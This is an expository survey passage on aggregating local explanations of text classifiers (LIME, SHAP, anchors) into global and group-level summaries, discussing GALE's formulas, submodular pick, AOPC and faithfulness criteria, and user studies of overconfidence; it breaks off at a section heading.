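# Pooling explanations of single predictions into global and group-level summaries

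## Explaining one prediction, and summarising many

Interpretability research tries to find out why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Much of it studies a trained model one prediction at a time. A researcher changes parts of an input and observes what happens to the output. The result is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation covers a whole corpus or population. One common way to get one is to compute many local explanations and pool them, a step the papers call aggregation. The pooled summary may not match the reason behind any individual prediction.

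A spam filter for toy reviews might mark one review as spam with probability 0.90, and a local explanation might highlight the word "great". That may satisfy the person who wrote the review. An auditor who has 10,000 reviews and must report what the model has learned needs to know whether "great" generally pushes reviews towards the spam label or mattered here only because of the words around it. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied a similar case, a classifier built on the language model BERT that detects spam in Amazon reviews of toys and games. When they pooled the local explanations, they found "Christmas" among the ten words that most favour the spam label, which a single review could not have shown. The explanations also took a long time to compute. The public code for one explanation method needed almost two days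 for 10,000 documents, and more than an hour even after they optimised it.

### Three kinds of local explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a straight-line approximation to the model around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random subsets of words from a text, run the model on each shortened version, and fit a linear model to the results, with more weight on versions close to the original:

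$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the model's probability for the class, $g$ is the linear stand-in, $z'$ records which words remain in the shortened text $z$, $D$ measures distance from the original, and $\Omega$ limits the explanation to at most $K$ words. The weight on "great" estimates how much the word's presence raises the spam probability for texts close to this review. Weights can also be negative. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache support a prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. The weight is not a guide to reviews far from this one. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the review, the linear stand-in fits badly, but the list of weights doesn't show this, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest also showing users an estimate of the fit.

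SHAP takes over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of the input (for text, its words) as the players and the model's output as the winnings:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$$

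$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output given only the features in $S$. The fraction averages the effect of feature $i$ over every order in which the features could become known. The scores and the base value $\phi_0$, which is the average output given no features, add up to the output, $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one scoring method has both this property and two others: features missing from the input get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

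In an invented example, the base value is 0.30, and the output is 0.50 if only "great" is known, 0.40 if only "gift" is known, and 0.90 if both are. "Great" adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.35. "Gift" adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its score is 0.25. Together the scores equal the gap of 0.60 between the base value and the output. Each score is a word's share of that gap and does not predict the effect of deleting the word. Deleting "great" would lower the probability by 0.50. In practice the calculation often also assumes that features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not. LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its hand-picked closeness weights and the penalty on length is dropped.

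An anchor is a condition that holds a prediction in place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, keep the condition $c$ fixed, let the rest of the input vary, and count how often the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{Precision}(c)=E_{z\sim D(z\mid c,x)}\big[\mathbb{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big]$$

They then look for the shortest condition with precision of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.05. In their opening example, a model predicts a person's salary, and "no education beyond high school" is the anchor for a prediction of at most $50,000. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the condition applies. A LIME explanation has no such condition, so a reader has to guess which other inputs it fits.

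For text, the condition is that certain words stay. In a restaurant review from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" anchor a positive prediction with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. This means that 97% of the altered reviews that kept all four words stayed positive, and about one text in eight contains all four. The precision applies to the four words jointly and is not the model's accuracy. "Bad" helps keep the prediction positive, presumably because "not" is also present. Where the model is confident, several sets of words may pass the threshold, and the standard software picks one of them at random. It also selects short anchors over widely applicable ones, because measuring coverage requires a corpus, which may not be available. Mor and colleagues use a simplified version in which every anchor is a single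 word occurrence, which makes anchors easy to count.

### Local, semi-global, global

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines the outer two levels. A local explanation is a simple model that approximates $f$ well inside a ball, meaning on all inputs within some distance $r$ of a given input. A global explanation must approximate $f$ well on the entire region where people intend to use it. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) call the level between these semi-global. They pool explanations only over pieces of text that share a context, in their case what a customer is doing in a conversation, such as naming a preferred hotel area. They argue that fully global pooling lacks relevance to individual predictions. In the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen,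 Reddy and Chandar (2021) treat class explanations, which summarise a model with regard to one output label, as a separate category. A list of "top spam words", for example, summarises the model across all inputs but only for the spam label.

The levels differ in more than size. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) defines the local relevance of a set of features $K$ as the probability that a random input gets the same label as $x$, provided it agrees with $x$ on $K$:

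$$\Pr\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_K=x_K\big]$$

This is the same idea as anchor precision. The global version uses the features to divide the whole population into groups, such as loan applicants with high income and low debt, instead of fixing the features' values. A good set of features produces groups within which decisions are consistent. The paper cites a result that, under certain assumptions about the data, a simple greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best global set, while the local problem admits no such approximation under the same assumptions. Finding features that explain decisions across a population can therefore be easier than finding those that determine a single decision, but a set that works well for most of the population may still leave decisions inconsistent within one applicant's group.

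Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in the LIME paper that a feature can matter globally but not in a given local context, or the reverse. A globally faithful summary would also be locally faithful, but for complex models nobody knows how to make one that people can also read. How much a short summary captures depends on the model. In the anchors paper, two rules covered 65% of the input space for a salary model and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions, with high precision, but the paper notes that both models behave simply over much of their range. The *ExplainReduce* paper (2025) presents a method for cutting a large set of local models down to a few. It reports a case in which a single sparse linear model covered only about 60% of the data points within the permitted error, and a small selection of local models did better.

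### Why the scores do not simply add up

The first problem with pooling explanations by adding each word's scores across all reviews is scale. LIME weights come from a separate regression for each input. SHAP scores share a unit, but their total differs between reviews. With a base value of 0.30, the scores sum to 0.65 for a review at 0.95 and to 0.25 for a review at 0.55. A word with a score of 0.20 in both accounts for less than a third of the total in the first review and four-fifths in the second. Even in a linear model with one fixed coefficient per feature, a feature's SHAP score varies between inputs, because it is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, the coefficient times the distance of the feature's value from its average. Anchors avoid the problem more crudely, because any word above the threshold counts as an anchor, whether it barely passed or held the prediction every time.

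Local scores are also noisy because they are estimated from random samples, so an irrelevant word occasionally gets a high one. Mor and colleagues point out that because "the" occurs so often, its occasional high scores can add up to a high global score. Dividing by the number of occurrences fixes this but creates the opposite problem, since a word that occurs once in the corpus and happens to be an anchor there gets the best possible score. Most formulas for pooling word scores are attempts to avoid both errors.

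The third problem is that one word can matter for opposite reasons in different inputs, which a better formula cannot fix. The anchors paper gives an example from a part-of-speech tagger. In "I want to play ball", the tagger labels "play" a verb, and the anchor is the particle before it. In "I went to a play yesterday", it labels "play" a noun, and the anchor is the determiner. An entry for "play" in a global table would mix the two. If scores are signed, a word that scores +0.30 in half the reviews and −0.30 in the other half averages zero and drops off the list. Averaging absolute values keeps the word on the list at 0.30 but loses the direction. This problem is the main argument for semi-global pooling, which helps to the extent that the groups separate contexts where the word has opposite effects.

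### Measuring the effect on one document

The usual check on a ranked list of words is to delete them in order and watch the prediction. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses the outcome into one number. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace it to work on image classifiers, where the ranked units were small squares of pixels. For one document it is

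$$\mathrm{AOPC}_L=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted and $x^{(k)}$ is the document without its $k$ top-ranked words. Say the spam probability of the toy review is 0.90, falls to 0.60 without "great", and to 0.50 once "price" is gone as well. The drops are 0.30 and 0.40, and AOPC is (0.30 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.23. The divisor is three because the sum includes the untouched document, whose drop is zero.

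The score depends on the order of deletion. If "price" goes first and its removal alone brings the probability only to 0.85, the same two words give (0.05 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.15. The score also depends on the starting probability. Even if the first deletion took the probability to zero, this review could score no more than (0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.60, and a review that began at 0.55 could reach only 0.37, so comparing raw scores between documents is a little unfair. Every deletion test also has the weakness that a text with gaps is unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the drop may come from the gaps themselves.

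Mor and colleagues adapted the measure to pooled lists. They rank the words once for the whole corpus, delete the listed words from each document, and average the results over all documents of the class. A document that contains none of the listed words contributes zero. The average therefore depends on both how often the listed words occur and how much they matter where they occur.

### What "relevant to this prediction" can mean

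That mixture is one reason to distinguish between different senses of "relevant". Suppose the corpus-wide spam list is "Christmas", "great" and "price", and the auditor wants to know whether it is relevant to the one toy review.

The least demanding test is whether the listed words occur in the review, and two of the three do. A single-word entry must occur in the review to pass any further test, but "the" would pass this one in nearly every review. A second test is whether the output changes when the listed words are removed, and here it falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The list could still fail a third test, which compares its ranking with that of the local explanation. The local explanation might rank "refund" first, a word too rare in the corpus to make the list. The list would then include two contributing words but omit the main one. This third test is only as reliable as the local explanation,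 so if LIME fitted the review badly, agreement with LIME is weak evidence that the list is right.

The sign of the effect needs a separate check. If deleting "loved" from a different review raises its spam probability from 0.60 to 0.90, the word was evidence against spam, and a spam list that includes it has the direction wrong for this review. PGI (prediction gap on important features), one of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the absolute size of the change, so the list would score 0.30. AOPC keeps the sign and, for this single deletion, equals (0 − 0.30) / 2 = −0.15. But AOPC is only a partial test of sign because it averages over several deletions, so a stronger word with the right sign can mask one with the wrong sign.

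### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that a good explanation need not pass all such tests together, even for one model and one input, without any pooling. They study faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, through three established criteria. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the changes in output that the attributions predict and the changes that occur. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top-ranked features remain, so low is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the top-ranked features are removed, so high is good.

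The input has four on/off features, all on, and the model gives it a score of 20. (Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities and changes no ranking.) Switching off feature 1 alone costs 12 points; features 2, 3 and 4 cost 3, 2 and 1. Three rival explanations assign these four features different attributions, and the tests on top features use the best two:

| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
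|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each criterion. A reproduces the four single-feature drops exactly but comes last on the other two criteria because the features interact. With only features 1 and 2 on, the score is 1, so feature 1, whose removal lowers the score most, contributes almost nothing without features 3 and 4. Keeping 1 and 2 is the same operation as deleting 3 and 4, so the same score of 1 counts against A under sufficiency and in favour of C under comprehensiveness. AOPC over two deletions, calculated from the same numbers, is 8.7 for A, 6.0 for B and 7.0 for C, which gives a fourth ordering.

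This example, with four features and a purpose-built score, proves that the criteria can disagree. It does not show how often they disagree on real text, though words do interact, as in "not bad". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things rather than giving noisy readings of one true quantity, so better measurement would not make them agree. An attribution can be read as a forecast of what each deletion does, as a ranking, or as a set of features that is enough to support the output. Each criterion tests one reading, and which reading matters depends on how the explanation will be used.

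They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. A Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If the entry for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The Shapley ranking is defensible as a division of responsibility but poor as advice to this applicant.

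Claims about pooled explanations also need to make clear which meaning is intended. Yuan and colleagues call AOPC "explanation relevance". A high AOPC means that deleting the pooled words lowers the probability of the predicted class, but it does not show whether the local explanation would have ranked those words first.

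## Summing and averaging word scores: LIME's pick of examples and the GALE study

The LIME paper already pools explanations over a corpus, but only to choose which examples to show users, who never see the pooled scores. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They argue that people should look at several explained predictions to judge a model, but few will read 10,000 of them. They therefore set a budget $B$, the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and choose that many with an algorithm they call submodular pick.

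### How submodular pick chooses

The algorithm runs LIME on every document and collects the results in a matrix $W$, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of word $j$'s weight in document $i$, or zero if the explanation leaves the word out. Each word then gets a global importance, the square root of its column total:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}$$

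A word that helps to explain many documents scores high. Ribeiro and colleagues do not derive the square root, but it slows the growth of the score, so a word with four times the total has only twice the importance. They use the formula only for text, because a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

The value of a set of documents $V$ is its coverage, the summed importance of all words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

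$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\big]\,I_j$$

Each word counts once toward coverage, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. Finding the set of $B$ documents with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large corpus. Submodular pick instead builds the set greedily, repeatedly adding whichever document raises coverage most until it has $B$ documents. The coverage a document would add never increases as the chosen set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

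Take an invented case in which the auditor of the toy-review classifier has three explained reviews and time to read two:

| | great | gift | price | refund | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Review B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Review C | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Column total | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | |
| Importance | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |

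The algorithm picks review A first. Review B would then add only "price", worth 0.50, while review C would add "price" and "refund", worth 0.90 together, so the auditor reads A and C, although C has the lowest coverage on its own.

Coverage ignores sign and counts any nonzero weight in full. Suppose "great" raises the spam probability in review A and lowers it in review B. The matrix would be the same if "great" raised the probability in both, so once A was chosen, B would add no coverage for "great", and the auditor would see only one of the word's two roles. The auditor does see a local explanation of each chosen review, which a table of averages cannot offer. But the procedure doesn't check whether those explanations apply to the reviews it left out, even those that contain the same words.

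### Experiments with the chosen examples

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on tasks where accuracy is misleading. In a simulation, they added ten artificial features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could improve its validation accuracy by using it. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the examples of both classes, so it was useless for telling them apart. They then trained pairs of random forests, models that combine many decision trees, until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

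A simulated user read $B$ explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial feature they contained, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than the other combinations, and its lead over LIME with random examples was clearest when the user saw only a few explanations. The task suits a method that maximises coverage, since the simulated user needs to see an artificial feature only once to distrust it everywhere.

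Two of the experiments with people used a classifier that separates Christian from atheist posts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The classifier got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A version trained without many of the words that do not generalise did worse on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%.

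Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and said which would do better in the real world. They read six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested each combination of explanation method and selection method with 100 people. All combinations worked well, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have led to the wrong classifier. Submodular pick helped people considerably more than random selection.

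In the other newsgroup experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Ten people each read ten posts with ten-word explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose more with submodular pick than with random posts. People removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. Each round took them 3.6 minutes and required no knowledge of machine learning.

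The paper's best-known experiment, on wolves and huskies, did not use submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students a balanced set of ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it.

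These results support choosing varied examples over random ones, but they provide little evidence about whether $I_j$ ranks words correctly. Coverage can work with a rather poor ranking, because a common word such as "the" stops counting once one chosen explanation contains it. If an auditor summarizes the model by listing words in order of $I_j$, any common word that $I_j$ overrates will appear too high in the list.

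### Three formulas and their assumptions

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) set out to test that use of the score in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They object that the LIME paper compares submodular pick only with random selection and never evaluates the importance function. Their proposal, GALE, consists of two alternative formulas, and they state what each one assumes about the model.

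The square root of the sum, called global LIME importance, rests on two assumptions. The first is that a word with higher attributions affects predictions more. This is reasonable within a document but doubtful across documents, because the scores differ in scale and depend on the length of the explanation. The second is that a word that occurs more often affects predictions more, which is plainly false of words such as "the".

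Van der Linden and colleagues keep the assumption about size and drop the one about frequency. Their first alternative divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero score:

$$I_j^{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{\sum_{i}|W_{ij}|}{\big|\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}\big|}$$

Averaging a word's scores gives a fair summary only if the word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. When there are many classes, its effect often varies, since a word can be decisive in posts about hockey and irrelevant in posts about medicine.

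Their homogeneity-weighted importance is meant for such words. It starts from the square-root score and reduces it for words whose scores are spread over many classes. For each word, the formula first calculates the share of importance that falls in each class $c$, where $S_c$ is the set of documents that the model assigns to $c$:

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}}$$

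It then measures the spread of these shares by their Shannon entropy, which is zero if all the importance falls in one class and highest if every class has an equal share:

$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},\qquad I_j^{H}=\Big(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i|W_{ij}|}$$

$H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word in the corpus. Entropy alone would rank words poorly, because all words that occur only once tie at zero. Multiplying by the square-root score separates them.

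Suppose "the" has a score of 0.01 in each of 400 reviews, and "refund" has a score of 0.50 in each of 4 reviews. For the entropy weighting, suppose also that the model classifies half of the 400 reviews and all 4 of the "refund" reviews as spam, and that no word in the corpus has a more extreme spread than these two.

| Word | Total | Square root of sum | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
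| the | 400 × 0.01 = 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| refund | 4 × 0.50 = 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

The square root of the sum ranks "the" first, while both alternatives rank "refund" first. The example depends on explanations that keep very small weights. If LIME keeps only the ten strongest words, "the" will seldom be among them for a long review, but it may be for a one-sentence review, where ten words can be nearly the whole text.

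The entropy weighting removes about 95% of a word's score even when three-quarters of its total is in one class. If one of the four "refund" reviews were not spam, the square root would bring the shares closer together, to 0.63 and 0.37, and the weighted score would fall from 1.41 to 0.07.

With two classes, the formula can also penalise a word for being consistent. "Terrible" might push the model towards "negative" both in a review that the model calls negative, where it supports the prediction, and in one that the model calls positive, where it counts against the prediction. Because the formula takes absolute values and groups them by predicted class, it treats "terrible" as if it pointed to both classes and lowers its importance.

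### Removing words by a global ranking

To compare the formulas, van der Linden and colleagues adapted AOPC. They rank all words once for the whole corpus. From each document they then remove the $K$ words of that document that stand highest in the global ranking, one after another, and record the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The result is averaged over the $N$ documents of the test set:

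$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{global}}(K)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words. If the global ranking begins "Christmas", "great", "price", a review with "great" and "price" but no "Christmas" loses "great" first and "price" next. Every document that is long enough loses $K$ words, unlike in the fixed-list version that Mor and colleagues use. AOPC-global therefore measures whether the global ranking orders the words within each document usefully, not how many documents contain words from a short printed list.

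That makes it a fairly direct test of whether a pooled ranking applies to single predictions, but van der Linden and colleagues compute the rankings from the same test documents on which they then remove words. If a word occurs in only one of those documents, its global average is just its local score there, so removing it by the average is the same as removing it by the local explanation. Rare words are common in text, so some of the success of averaging may come from this overlap. They do not split the results by word frequency, which would show how much. Computing the ranking on one set of documents and testing it on another would avoid the problem.

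Van der Linden and colleagues ran the comparison on two tasks. The first was to classify 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, reached an accuracy of 0.85. The second was to sort the roughly 20,000 posts of 20 Newsgroups into their 20 groups. A CNN, a network that detects patterns in short stretches of text, reached an accuracy of about 0.75. Both networks used GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had computed from large amounts of text. The study removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, and compared every ranking with random removal, averaged over five runs.

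On both tasks, LIME's importance score did only slightly better than random removal. Its curve started no more steeply than the random curve, so the words it ranked as most important, which were removed first, mattered no more than the average word. Averaging and entropy weighting both gave higher curves with a much steeper start. Averaging did slightly better on the two-class task, and entropy weighting did better by a wider margin on the 20-class task.

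Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each local explanation covers both. With 20, an explanation covers only the predicted class, and low scores in other groups pull down the average of a word that is decisive in one. This is plausible, and the formulas behave that way on invented numbers. Suppose "goal" scores 0.40 in ten hockey posts and 0.02 in five posts from each of the other 19 groups, while "people" scores 0.10 in five posts from every group. Averaging ranks "people" first, at 0.10 against 0.06. Entropy weighting reduces "people" to zero and leaves "goal" with about 0.18, if some other word in the corpus occurs in only one group. The penalty for consistent words such as "terrible" may also have hurt entropy weighting's results on the two-class task, though the experiment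 does not test this.

They also plotted the top ten words per class for eight of the 20 newsgroups. The square-root score produced recognisable words for hockey, baseball and space, but it also ranked common words and punctuation marks highly for several classes. Averaging removed the common words but gave distinct clusters for only a minority of the classes, while entropy weighting gave them for most. The removal test is stronger evidence than these plots, because a classifier can rely on punctuation or message headers, so a list that looks sensible may still misrepresent the model.

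These results cover only small networks from 2019 with fixed word vectors, and one explanation method. The finding that the choice of formula matters has held up better than the ranking of the formulas, which Mor and colleagues later found reversed.

### People who pool explanations in their heads

Submodular pick shows the reader a handful of explained cases, and the reader has to work out how the model treats the rest. The students in the wolf experiment managed this, but their classifier had one simple rule to find. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder model to test whether local explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described this bias in 2002. People tend to believe they understand complex things, such as a crossbow, until someone asks them to explain how those things work.

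The model, a random forest of 100 trees, predicted the risk of loan default from seven features, such as the number of dependents. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with each cell coloured by its SHAP score. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the base value of 32%. Participants could sort the table, draw new requests and try out invented applicants. Forty people, recruited through a university, took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Few had practical knowledge of AI.

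At each stage, participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of individual values and how these interact.

| Mean self-rating after | With moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
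| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group's final rating was lower than its rating before it had seen any explanation. Participants had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought. They got 2.85 of the eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would yield about 1.9. The scoring was strict, because the six questions with five answers required participants to choose the right one of five risk ranges. Over all eight questions, their answers were off by an average of 1.07 ranges with a moderator and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

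The study by Chromik and colleagues shows overconfidence more clearly than its cause. No group answered the prediction questions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the SHAP scores helped or misled participants. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 with no explanations. Most of the later drop in that rating came only after participants learned how badly they had done, which would lower anyone's confidence.

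Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how participants generalised wrongly. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found an applicant who broke the rule. Some assumed that an effect keeps its direction as a value rises, and called the model illogical when it did not. Others based rules on only some of the relevant features, for instance concluding that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk without considering another feature that mattered, such as gender. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged by how much, and some found it hard to tell when an outlier justified a general rule. A few asked for the table to group similar applicants whose feature values had consistent effects, which is close to what semi-global methods provide.

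People also make the opposite mistake when they apply a summary of the whole model to a single case. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people explanations of simple models that predict disease risk. The models were transparent, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were correct. One explanation was a bar chart of global feature importance, which showed how much each feature mattered overall but not in which direction. About 68% of participants correctly judged a statement that the chart could settle. They also judged a statement that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart could not settle this, but fewer than 39% said so, and those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right. LIME's importance score and both GALE alternatives also pool absolute values, which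 removes the direction of each feature's effect, and many readers infer one anyway.

That study's successor, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), looks at the same kind of overreach, though neither study repeats Chromik's procedure. In interviews, nine people without training in machine learning studied explanations of one applicant's score for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation showed how that applicant's score would change if a single feature varied, and all nine assumed that the same trends held for other applicants. More information did not reliably help. One participant saw the model's global importance ranking after the applicant's local one, could not work out why they differed, and called the discrepancy "very confusing".

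The researchers then tested a remedy online with 316 people. Each person answered ten questions about an explanation. Six could not be answered from the explanation, including whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. People given only local feature importance got 49.3% right overall and 67.6% right on the answerable questions, which implies about 37% on the rest. A second group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and they got 61.5% right overall. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did contain the answer, and they got 76.0% right. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

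The chatbot groups' accuracy also rose on the answerable questions, to about 80%, so they had not just become more cautious. Caution may still have helped their scores, because people who have repeatedly heard that an explanation cannot answer their question may choose "cannot tell" more often, and that was usually the right answer on this test.

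## Counting anchors across a corpus: Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld

Unlike LIME weights, anchors can be pooled by counting, because a word either passes the precision threshold or it doesn't. Mor and colleagues (AAAI 2024) built a global summary from these counts. They wanted to show an analyst, in minutes rather than hours, the words that most influence each class.

### From sets of words to single words

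The original method returns sets of words. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example "This movie is not bad", which the model classifies as positive and for which the anchor is "not" and "bad" together. If a text lacks either word, the anchor gives no information about what the model will predict. The algorithm starts with an empty condition and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest estimated precision, until the condition passes the precision threshold.

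Mor and colleagues test each word occurrence on its own. In a document $d$ with word $w$ at position $i$, the occurrence $(w,i)$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\Delta_d}\big[f(x)=f(d)\mid (w,i)\in x\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here $\Delta_d$ is a distribution over altered versions of $d$, and $\tau$ is the precision threshold of 0.95. To produce the altered versions, they hide some of the other words and fill each blank with a word drawn from the 500 that the language model DistilBERT ranks as most probable there.

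Ribeiro and colleagues instead replaced words with others of the same part of speech and similar meaning, while their public software by default replaces them with the placeholder "UNK". The choice affects which words count as anchors. In a review that praises a toy as "great", replacing that word with "UNK" would remove the praise. If the language model tends to replace it with "good" or "lovely", the review still praises the toy, and the prediction may stay the same whichever word is held fixed.

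Each word then gets two counts for each class $c$:

$$A^{+}(w,c)=\sum_{d\in S[c]}\big|\{i:(w,i)\in \mathrm{Anc}(d)\}\big|,\qquad A^{-}(w,c)=\sum_{d\in S[c]}\big|\{i:(w,i)\in d\setminus \mathrm{Anc}(d)\}\big|$$

$S[c]$ contains the documents that the model assigns to class $c$, and $\mathrm{Anc}(d)$ is the set of anchors in $d$. $A^{+}$ is the word's anchor frequency, a measure that Yuan and colleagues later applied to dialogue. $A^{-}$ counts the word's occurrences that are not anchors. Their sum is the number of times the word occurs in $S[c]$.

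A word in $A^{-}$ may still matter in combination with others. In "This movie is not bad", keeping only "bad" allows versions such as "This movie is very bad", and keeping only "not" allows "This movie is not good". If the model classifies enough of these versions as negative, both words go into $A^{-}$, although together they determine the prediction. A summary built on $A^{+}$ therefore omits reasons that combine several words. Mor and colleagues leave combinations to future work because there are so many candidates.

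A word in $A^{+}$ may also be unimportant, because the definition does not compare its precision with how often the prediction stays the same when no word is fixed. If the model still classifies 96% of all altered versions of a review as spam, an irrelevant "the" has a precision of 0.96 and counts as an anchor, as does nearly every other word in the review. Some of the noise in the counts may therefore be systematic and come mostly from documents on which the model is very confident.

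### Errors in anchors on text

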